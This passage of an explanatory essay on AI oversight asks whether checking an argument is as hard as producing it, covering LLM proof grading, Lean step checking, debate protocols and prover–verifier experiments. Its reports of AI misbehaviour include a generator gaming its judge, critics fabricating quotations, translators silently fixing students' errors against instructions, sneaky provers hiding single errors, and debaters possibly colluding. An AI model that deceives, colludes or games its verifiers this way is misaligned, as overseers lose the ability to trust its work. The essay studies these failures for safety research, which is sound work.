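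The drop from 0.69 to 0.53 somewhat supports the equivalence claim. Ospanov and colleagues explain that a model without the aids has to work out a correct solution and then mark the attempt against it. If step checking worked as its supporters hope, a verifier could judge the attempt directly and would gain little from a reference solution. However, the marking scheme also lists how many points each part is worth. A model without it might find every flaw and still deduct the wrong number of points, so the drop overstates how much a verifier needs the solution to find flaws. Some smaller models even agreed more closely with the experts without the aids, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution.

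With the marking scheme, most models graded too generously. GPT-5 gave about one point too many on average, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave three too many. Without the scheme, GPT-5 was too harsh by more than half a point. Being too generous is worse than being too harsh for a verifier that must not accept wrong arguments.

The study also found that taking the most common of 16 marks from the same model improved agreement by only about 5 percent over a single mark. The researchers had set the models to vary little from run to run, which limits what repetition could achieve, but voting also can't catch a flaw that the model misses every time.

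*FaithSieve* (2026) scores a verifier on whether it judges a proof correctly and on whether it identifies the first erroneous step, because a mark alone does not show whether the model found the flaw or marked the solution down for another reason. Newer models may do better than those in the olympiad study, several of which date from 2025 or earlier.

### Translating each step into Lean

A formal language removes one source of error, because a program such as Lean's kernel checks each formal step by fixed rules. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system intended to bring this kind of checking to proofs that students write in English and mathematical notation. Language models split the text into small claims, translate each into Lean and look for a formal proof of it. The system then translates the result back, so that students can see how it interpreted each step and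 whether the step passed.

Twenty-three students in a university linear algebra course used the system in study sessions and submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 1,038 of the steps correct and 117 wrong. The system accepted only one of the wrong steps that it translated faithfully. It took that step for a reminder of a known fact and so never checked it.

Translation caused more trouble. The system mistranslated 2 percent of the correct steps but about 19 percent of the wrong ones (22 of 117). Students often made small slips, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) before multiplying. Lean would not accept the resulting statement, so the translation model silently corrected it, despite instructions to preserve mistakes. Lean could then confirm a claim the student had not made.

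False alarms on single steps add up over a whole proof. The system wrongly flagged 4 percent of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully, but it reported an error in 11 of the 56 correct proofs, or 20 percent. The proofs averaged between eight and nine steps. If the false alarms had been independent, nearly 30 percent of correct proofs of that length would have had at least one, so the false alarms probably clustered in the same proofs.

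Most false alarms arose because the system could not find a formal proof of a true step, and a failed search does not show that a step is false. When its search fails, *ProofFlow* (2025), a similar system, tries to disprove the step. If it succeeds, it attributes the error to the original text. If it can neither prove nor disprove the step, it attributes the failure to its own prover, and the reader still doesn't know whether the step holds.

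The students had to judge whether the translation was faithful. They agreed with the experts on 87 percent of faithful translations and 83 percent of unfaithful ones. They tended to look first at the steps with error messages, so they sometimes overlooked a mistranslation that the system had marked as correct. Still, judging a translation was a smaller job than judging a proof. One student, who could doubt a whole proof while trusting its parts, said "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct".

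Lean also sets no limit on the size of a step. Some students wrote down the conclusion without a complete argument, and on easier problems the system verified the step by finding the missing argument itself, which meant solving the problem. Guo and colleagues had anticipated this and built in a warning for large jumps, but they had to decide in advance, for every problem, which intermediate results a student must write out. One student learned from the comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, which was not the reason the student had in mind.

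Guo and colleagues suggest that similar systems could check whether a tax rule gives the result a taxpayer claims. This seems feasible because the rules are written down and a program can apply them. To put the class-size memo into Lean, someone would first have to define when a district's schools are enough like Tennessee's for the experiment to apply, and the reader would still have to judge that definition.

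## Recognising a flaw once a critic has pointed it out

If a colleague, acting as a critic, tells the reader of the class-size memo that it never explains where the new teachers would come from, the reader can look through the memo, see that the colleague is right, and send it back without knowing whether smaller classes would help the district. If critics can reliably point out such flaws, then premise 3 of the argument for the equivalence claim, that the reader would need to know the answer, is false.

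Confirming a flaw that a critic has pointed out is easier than confirming that an argument has none, because the reader can check one place instead of examining every step and looking for omissions. Paul Christiano made this point about software in his exchange with John Wentworth, writing that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem but in practice quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. An attacker can put all his effort into hiding a weakness in one spot, while a defender has to spread hers over the whole program. The attacker loses this advantage once a report names the spot.

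The Heartbleed bug shows how much harder it can be to find a flaw than to confirm one. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a feature that let one computer send another a short message, state its length, and get the same message back. The library didn't check the stated length against the actual message. Anyone who sent one word and claimed it was 64,000 characters long got back the word and whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords. The code was public, yet the flaw stayed in it from 2012 to 2014. Once it was reported, a programmer could confirm it in minutes by sending such a message to a test server.

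Deciding whether a program has a hole is in NP if an attack runs quickly, because running the attack confirms the hole. Deciding whether a program has no hole is then in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, but a "yes" answer may not. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ.

A supervisor can use the difference between finding a flaw and recognising one by having a critic as capable as the generator search for flaws, then checking only what it finds. She will reject every wrong argument only if the critic can find a flaw in each one and she can recognise that flaw when she sees it. Opponents of this plan have challenged both conditions.

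### When the verifier cannot confirm the flaw

Wentworth cited juries, which he called notoriously unreliable. Lawyers in a trial point out the problems in each other's cases, so if juries still go wrong, he argued, there must be problems that an ordinary person cannot verify even after being shown them. He thought it would be a large jump to assume that smarter people never have the same difficulty.

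Another participant replied that juries can be unreliable for other reasons. A jury that never hears a crucial piece of evidence may reach a false verdict even if it understands every argument. To support Wentworth, a study would have to show that juries misjudge the lawyers' arguments, not only that they reach false verdicts.

Wentworth's other objection is harder to answer. Christiano had asked for an example of a security hole that people could not confirm even after someone described it. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such holes if they existed, so the lack of examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking for examples among the entries to a contest for deliberately obscure code.

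This objection is weaker when the critic can demonstrate the flaw. Someone who knows nothing about encryption can still see passwords appear on a screen. But if a critic says the Tennessee schools differed from the district's in some way that matters, the reader has no test to run. She has to judge the criticism much as she judged the memo, and a bad criticism may fool her too.

A critic's failure to find a flaw can be evidence that an argument is sound, but it isn't proof, just as the lack of a known attack doesn't prove that a cipher is secure. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed, and the critic finds a flaw in 90 percent of those and never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds nothing, the chance that the argument is flawed falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But if the generator learns to use only the kinds of flaw that this critic misses, the chance stays at 50 percent.

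### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and each wins when the other loses. This gives the critic a strong reason to find flaws, so its silence should be more informative. If the same model plays both parts, the critic becomes more skilled whenever the generator does.

The debaters can also narrow a large dispute to a small one. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation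 describes a different version from the one the company uses. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the program.

In principle, a critic can help a judge find a flaw even in an argument too long for anyone to read. Suppose an argument has 2^20 steps, about a million, and exactly one is bad. The critic names the half that contains the bad step, then the half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with little time can correctly answer every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more.

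But perfect play may require unlimited computing power. A critic who chose halves at random would reach the bad step about once in a million debates. So debate depends on the hope that refuting a lie is no harder than telling it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states a similar condition, that models must get better at refuting as they get better at arguing in general.

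### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions before judges who knew little physics. The researchers fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the rules prevent this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. But the researchers found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the argument contains a fatal error, because they know its conclusion is false, but neither can find the error.

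Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows quickly that a number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
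2. It has no prime factor greater than X, apart from itself.
3. So it is prime.

At least one of the first two claims is false. If the honest debater could always tell which one, she could repeat the process to factor the number, and nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time. She can only say that one of the dishonest debater's claims must be wrong because her own argument is good, and he can say the same about hers. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides each range of numbers into smaller ranges, and a check of almost any of them will find no factor, just as he said.

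Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would really defeat a debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in her proof would be much easier to find than factors. If so, the judge can treat the failure to find an error as evidence for her proof without treating the failure to find a factor as evidence for the other argument.

Other obfuscated arguments are less conspicuous, and Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct them. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Suppose A is "the quintillionth decimal digit of pi is even". The second assertion is false if the digit is even, and the first is false if it is odd. (Logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false.) The debater can defend each assertion by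 splitting it in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds he has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

A judge would wonder what pi has to do with the question, so the recipe also requires each statement to be relevant and to sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano managed this for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs. The honest arguments were also long and complex. Two of the ones they show had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. In the most detailed claims, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether something was certain or 96 percent likely. Such small doubts add up over a long argument. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and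 Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

### Why this revives the equivalence claim

The critic can't point to the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so the verifier has nothing to confirm. If she accepts long arguments whenever the critic fails to name a flaw, she will accept obfuscated ones, but if she rejects every long argument that one mistake could ruin, she will also reject many sound ones. To accept only the sound ones, she has to know whether an argument contains a mistake, and the only sign of it may be that the conclusion is false. So premise 3 seems to be true for these arguments after all.

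Commenters on the post suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. This helps only if the debater can explain her suspicion. After solving hundreds of problems, a physicist may feel that a certain approach is needlessly messy. Her feeling may be good evidence, but she cannot turn it into steps for a judge without that experience.

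However, a fully robust verifier needs only one acceptable argument for each question. For RSA-2048, the primality test gives her one, because the proof that the test is reliable is short enough to check in full. She can therefore reject every argument about ranges of factors and still learn that the number is not prime. The equivalence claim holds only for questions where every sound argument the generator can produce is both too long to check and so fragile that one mistake would ruin it.

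Barnes and Christiano believe that, for many important decisions, experts can often be 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson can check. In complexity terms, the two researchers concluded that debaters with realistic computing power can establish only what lies in MA, a class much like NP except that the verifier can make random choices and has a small chance of error. As far as anyone knows, MA falls far short of PSPACE.

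### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors first avoided the problem with a method called doubly-efficient debate. The generator has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, and an honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win. For a change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses the main attraction of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read most of the argument.

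Their 2025 protocol, prover–estimator debate, keeps that attraction by asking less of the critic. He no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, it works roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits her argument into a few subclaims.
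3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account the outcomes of the earlier ones.
4. The protocol draws an outcome for each subclaim at random, using Bob's probabilities, and compares the result with the probability he gave for the claim above. Alice gains points if he was inconsistent and she correctly predicted the direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They then repeat the process with this subclaim.
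6. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with every round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when a later round exposes Bob's error.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible values of its smaller prime factor into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain it as far as anyone can tell. Bob knows that there is a factor but not where it is, so for each range he gives a 90 percent probability that it contains no factor. Alice picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. If a judge could settle the matter at once, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, which averages to zero. She can profit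 on average only if she finds a flaw in Bob's estimates, which would require knowing more than he does about where the factor is. In the older kind of debate, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The power he needs grows very fast with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits have to be small. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so it can't be used to train him on hard questions.

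The protocol can also put honest provers at a disadvantage. If Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, Bob can give each step a probability of 99 percent. This implies only a 37 percent chance that the whole proof is correct, yet Bob is off by just one percentage point on each step, so Alice has no large error to point to. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. A split is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the whole by less than ρε. In the main theorem ρ is 1/2, so errors have to shrink as they pass from the subclaims to the claim above. The 100-step proof is far from stable, but an argument that needs only a majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence is very stable, since lowering the probability of each from 100 to 99 percent hardly affects the result.

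An unstable argument does not help a dishonest Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the stability requirement as a limit on the protocol's usefulness and not on its safety. They show that a developer can make an argument stable by finding many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. But safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which a person would have to check by other means because the protocol doesn't. If a memo cites ten studies in favour of smaller classes and all ten used the same flawed test, they could all be wrong.

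The guarantee also concerns averages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the rewards push the prover towards right answers on most questions, but not that the judge can tell who is right on every one. The protocol therefore does not produce a fully robust verifier, and someone could accept the theorem and still believe the equivalence claim. The theorem matters more to a supervisor who would settle for a well-trained generator. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* still described the protocol as a solution for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

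In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the two roles. The models had to judge proposed answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and two larger models judged the smallest claims. Guan and Hou report that the players settled into degenerate strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. They conclude that the right incentives do not guarantee that training will find the right behaviour.

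Guan and Hou's measurements mostly show models that hardly learned. The main experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, and versions with 3 and 8 billion did little better. The smallest prover stayed close to its original behaviour and earned mostly negative rewards, while its estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50 percent. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the protocol. They kept the debates short and did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment gives little evidence about the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

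### Five pairs of critics and judges

It is easier to test whether a weak judge can use a good criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or a puzzle with coloured grids. A copy of the same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw debates without a critic, in which the proposer defended its own solution. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so it couldn't do well by accepting everything.

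| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

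The critic helped three judges a great deal and the other two hardly at all. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, mainly because the judge then did better without a critic. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the critic made judges accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Rounds of argument after the first criticism changed almost nothing.

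One programming problem in the study asks for a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which a certain total equals s. To get the total, you count the points at or below each point and add up the counts. The proposed program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers, describes how the judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the total is always at least 2n − 1. For three points the smallest total is 5, so the program would wrongly try to build a tree with a total of 3. The judge worked through this case, which only required adding 3, 1 and 1, and rejected the program without having to write a correct one.

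Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, failed in just the way Wentworth feared. A program worked for every n from 1 upwards but gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic correctly identified this case. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 separately, although the program contained no such code, and rejected the criticism with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues found that in all five pairs, the debater was better at judging solutions than at producing them. The debaters solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems and judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly. This generator–verifier gap did not predict which judges would benefit from the critic. Judges benefited when the critic was better than they were at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs where the judge did not benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the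 critic had little to add.

Those two judges also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B checked for itself in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With one, this fell to between 16 and 31 percent, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The successful judges checked for themselves in at least 78 percent of cases, with or without a critic. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations from the simpler one that the successful models were more capable overall.

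The grid-puzzle results are weaker evidence against the equivalence claim, in its practical sense, than they look. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13 percent of the puzzles alone, but with a critic it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.91 out of 1 in judging solutions. A judge could get this score by copying a good critic. The rewritten June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added mathematics problems, concedes that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's greater skill, with the judge merely approving its verdicts. In the programming pairs, the judges' recall, the share of cases they caught, was between 0.78 and 0.90 when the critic was right and between 0.47 and 0.56 when it was wrong. The wrong criticisms probably concerned harder problems, which would explain part of the difference.

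A verifier that copied the critic would be trusting it instead of recognising a flaw, which would defeat the purpose of the reply. Copying worked here because the critics were free to agree with correct solutions and had no reason to deceive. To distinguish copying from recognition, researchers have to ask what the judge thinks is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law and programming, with experts' notes on the errors. It scores a model on its verdict and, separately, on whether it identifies the error that the experts found. In one test, every criticism reaches the right verdict on a program but misidentifies the program's errors, so a model that checks only the verdict will miss what is wrong with the criticism.

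### Critics that want to win

A critic rewarded for winning may find more flaws, but it may also invent them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the Gemini model learned to fool the judge. With a critic that earned points whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The Gemini model's accuracy on new problems then peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with the answer key. It also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

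But the critic also fooled the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations, falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

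In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a lying critic is acceptable as long as the generator learns to give correct solutions. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. If both were already misaligned, they could cooperate to deceive the judge, and the critic would not report the flaws it found.

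Training the critic harder may not help much. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having models write many solutions and criticisms and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems and proofs in Lean, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest led to overfitting: the judge approved more solutions, but fewer were correct. Adding a critic reduced the overfitting, but also selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. The study used only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit. In the same study, critics without room for private reasoning often announced and withdrew several flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge discounted their criticisms.

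Kenton and colleagues tested a critic's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to get a judge to accept them. When they trained the critic only to label solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge, a weaker model, of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

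Part of the trouble may be that Kenton and colleagues asked the judge whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. When the critic points out a real flaw, the judge can no longer rely on the solution but still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and it may have to solve the problem itself to find out. A verifier that rejects any argument with flawed reasoning can stop after confirming the flaw.

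## Verifiers that resist most wrong arguments but not all

Even with careful step checking and a good critic, a verifier will sometimes accept a wrong argument. People who give the third reply to the equivalence claim think this may not matter, because nobody needs a verifier that rejects every wrong argument on every question. A cashier who holds a banknote up to the light could not detect a perfect forgery, but hardly any forgers can make one, so the check is still worth doing. Likewise, a school board only needs to catch the bad memos that its own analysts and AI systems are likely to write. A proof that a fully robust verifier must be able to solve the task would not apply to a verifier that only has to meet this lower standard.

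This reply does not challenge the equivalence claim. Supporters of the reply have to show that a supervisor can safely rely on an imperfect verifier. That depends on which wrong arguments the verifier accepts and how hard the generator searches for them.

### Four limits on a guarantee

A supervisor can relax the soundness requirement by applying it only to arguments from certain generators. Researchers who propose ways to align AI systems make honest mistakes, but they rarely design an unsafe proposal to look safe. A reviewer might judge their work well and still misjudge proposals from a model that was rewarded in training for winning approval.

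She can also limit the effort that goes into deceiving the verifier, measured in attempts, training steps or money. A verifier that resists deception after a thousand training steps may fail after ten thousand. Or she can restrict the questions, and trust the verifier on school arithmetic but not on economics.

The last option is to allow an error rate, which can still come with a guarantee against every generator. Suppose someone claims that the matrix C is the product of two large matrices A and B. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to test this without multiplying A and B. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. This takes far less work than computing the product, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. The probability that a wrong C passes seven independent tests is at most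 1 in 128, no matter how it was produced.

One definition covers all four limits. Let G be a set of generators, possibly limited to those that a certain amount of training could produce. Let D be a distribution of questions and δ an error rate. A verifier is robust with respect to G, D and δ if, for every generator in G, the verifier has at most a δ chance of accepting a wrong argument from that generator on a question drawn from D. Full soundness requires G to contain every generator, δ to be zero, and the guarantee to hold for each question separately.

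An error rate averaged over questions can be misleading. A rate of 1 percent might mean that any wrong argument has a 1 percent chance of passing, or that the verifier can always be fooled on one question in a hundred. In the second case, a generator that can choose its questions will succeed every time. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by separately limiting the chance of accepting each false claim. Their method requires knowing how often each check can pass a false claim, as is known for Freivalds' test.

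### Rejecting good work is the cheaper mistake

Jan Leike joined the 2022 exchange in which Wentworth and Christiano discussed whether people could check alignment research written by AI. He argued that precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, matters much more than recall, the share of good proposals that the reviewer accepts, because extra computing power can make up for poor recall. If a reviewer accepts only one good proposal in ten, the generator has to write ten good ones for each that passes, but the developer still ends up with a good proposal. If most of what the reviewer accepts is bad, generating more proposals does not help.

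Leike distinguished two versions of the claim that evaluating is easier than generating. In the strong version, people never accept a bad alignment proposal, though they may reject some good ones. Training on human approval should then be enough to build a first AI system that helps with alignment research. He thought this version was unlikely to be true, but did not rule it out for the first useful systems. He was more optimistic about the weaker version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. The assistance he had in mind was mainly AI critics that point out flaws.

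### Sneaky provers and small verifiers

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues measured how well verifiers resist a limited amount of deception, using grade-school word problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Training went in rounds:

1. A verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
2. A prover learned to write solutions for this verifier. Half the time its instructions were to be helpful, and it earned the most for right solutions that the verifier found convincing. The rest of the time its instructions were to be sneaky, and it earned the most for convincing wrong ones.
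3. A fresh verifier learned from a mixture of earlier and newer solutions, and the next round began.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as high as right ones. But the helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with two sets of instructions, which might have slowed the sneaky one down, so the researchers also attacked each verifier with provers that played only the sneaky role. They tried three reward schemes, one of which rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier whether or not the solution was right.

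The verifiers differed in how much computing power had gone into their initial training, compared with the prover's:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth round |
| 1/100 | No attack worked after the first round within 8,000 training steps |
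| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

If resisting wrong arguments required only the ability to solve the problems, the largest verifier, which was the same size as the prover, should have gained at least as much from training as the others. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, robustness depends partly on how well the prover can predict the verifier's mistakes. However, the result concerns improvement from round to round and does not show that the largest verifier was the easiest to fool. The smallest verifier's failure is consistent with a weaker form of the equivalence claim, that a verifier needs some skill at the task to check arguments at all.

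The verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute is the best evidence here for the third reply, since it withstood far more capable attackers. But it had learned from many solutions labelled using known answers, and the problems were easy, so it may have been able to solve many of them itself. Kirchner and colleagues assume in their theory that the verifier cannot produce a solution on its own. The experiment counts against the equivalence claim only to the extent that the verifiers they trained were unable to do so.

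A verifier "withstood" an attack if the attack failed to meet the criterion for success, which depended on the reward scheme. Under two of the schemes, an attack succeeded when 95 percent of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as a helpful prover's correct ones. Under the scheme that ignored correctness, it succeeded when fewer than 20 percent of the solutions were correct. A verifier could withstand an attack by these criteria and still give some wrong solutions very high scores.

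The successful deceptions grew subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one error, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 scored short portions of these solutions, the average score rose over the rounds, but the worst portion still scored very low. A capable model could therefore still detect the flaw if it looked at the right portion. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became worse at judging sneaky solutions and better at judging helpful ones. The researchers acknowledge that the sneaky part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

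Kirchner and colleagues say that their attacks were far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in a model family. They did not try the common attacks that require access to a verifier's internal workings, and they stopped each attack after a fixed amount of training, so a longer one might have succeeded. They used a single set of fairly standardised problems with known answers, and expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hoped that a model trained on questions with known answers would stay easy to check on other questions, but did not test this.

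### Letting one model solve and another explain

In the 2024 experiment, a prover trained to write for a weak verifier solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent for one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid it by training one model to find the answer and another to turn its reasoning into something people can check.

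*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts this suggestion into practice. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution for the verifier and must keep the solver's final answer, while a sneaky translator argues for a wrong one. When the solver is wrong, both translators argue for a false answer, and an ideal verifier rejects both. The paper proves that in the game's equilibria, where no player can gain by changing strategy, the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is sound and complete. This proof applies to ideal players, which training may not produce.

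In the experiment, a solver with 7 billion parameters answered 57.0 percent of grade-school problems correctly, and accuracy with its translator was 56.9 percent. A single model trained to solve and explain at once scored 22.3 percent. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two tasks, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which the paper lists as another possible main cause of the low score. The translator's text became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but nobody tested whether people could check it more easily.

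This work makes completeness easier to achieve, because if a verifier rejects a right answer whose explanation it can't follow, the translator can write another explanation without solving the problem again. There is less evidence about soundness. The sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier became harder to fool. Two rounds are too few to show how much harder to fool it would become with more training.

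### A stronger model defends wrong answers

More recent tests pit a stronger model against a weaker one without training either for the purpose. They use a protocol from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), in which a prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five separately checkable claims. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the most doubtful claim. After a challenge, the prover replies and the verifier decides again. The argument fails if the verifier has not accepted it by a fixed limit.

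In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues used this protocol to test deception on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The prover, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answer and instructions to defend a wrong one. The verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was not given these instructions. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases, or 6.1 percent. In a second test, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1 percent, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

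Haiku answers 71 percent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly by itself, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5*. The figure could shift with the amount of reasoning the model is allowed, but it implies that Haiku would get about 57 of the 198 questions wrong. Even if all 18 wrong answers it accepted in the second test were to those 57 questions, it still rejected the arguments for wrong answers on more than two thirds of the questions it could not answer by itself.

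Haiku resisted more wrong arguments than its own answers would explain, which is some evidence against the equivalence claim. But Haiku may have resisted them because it demands a lot whenever it is unsure. A verifier like that will reject many wrong arguments and many right ones without being able to tell them apart. When Sonnet argued honestly, Haiku accepted only 101 of its 151 right answers without a change of answer. Haiku may also have ruled out the wrong option without knowing which of the other three was right.

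Haiku accepted a larger share of honest mistakes than of deliberate lies. When Sonnet chose a wrong answer in good faith, Haiku accepted it in 7 of 47 cases, or 15 percent. Haiku probably did worse on honest mistakes because Sonnet makes them on hard questions, whereas the deception tests also included all the easy ones. The error rate may therefore be much higher than 6 or 9 percent on the questions where a supervisor most needs help.

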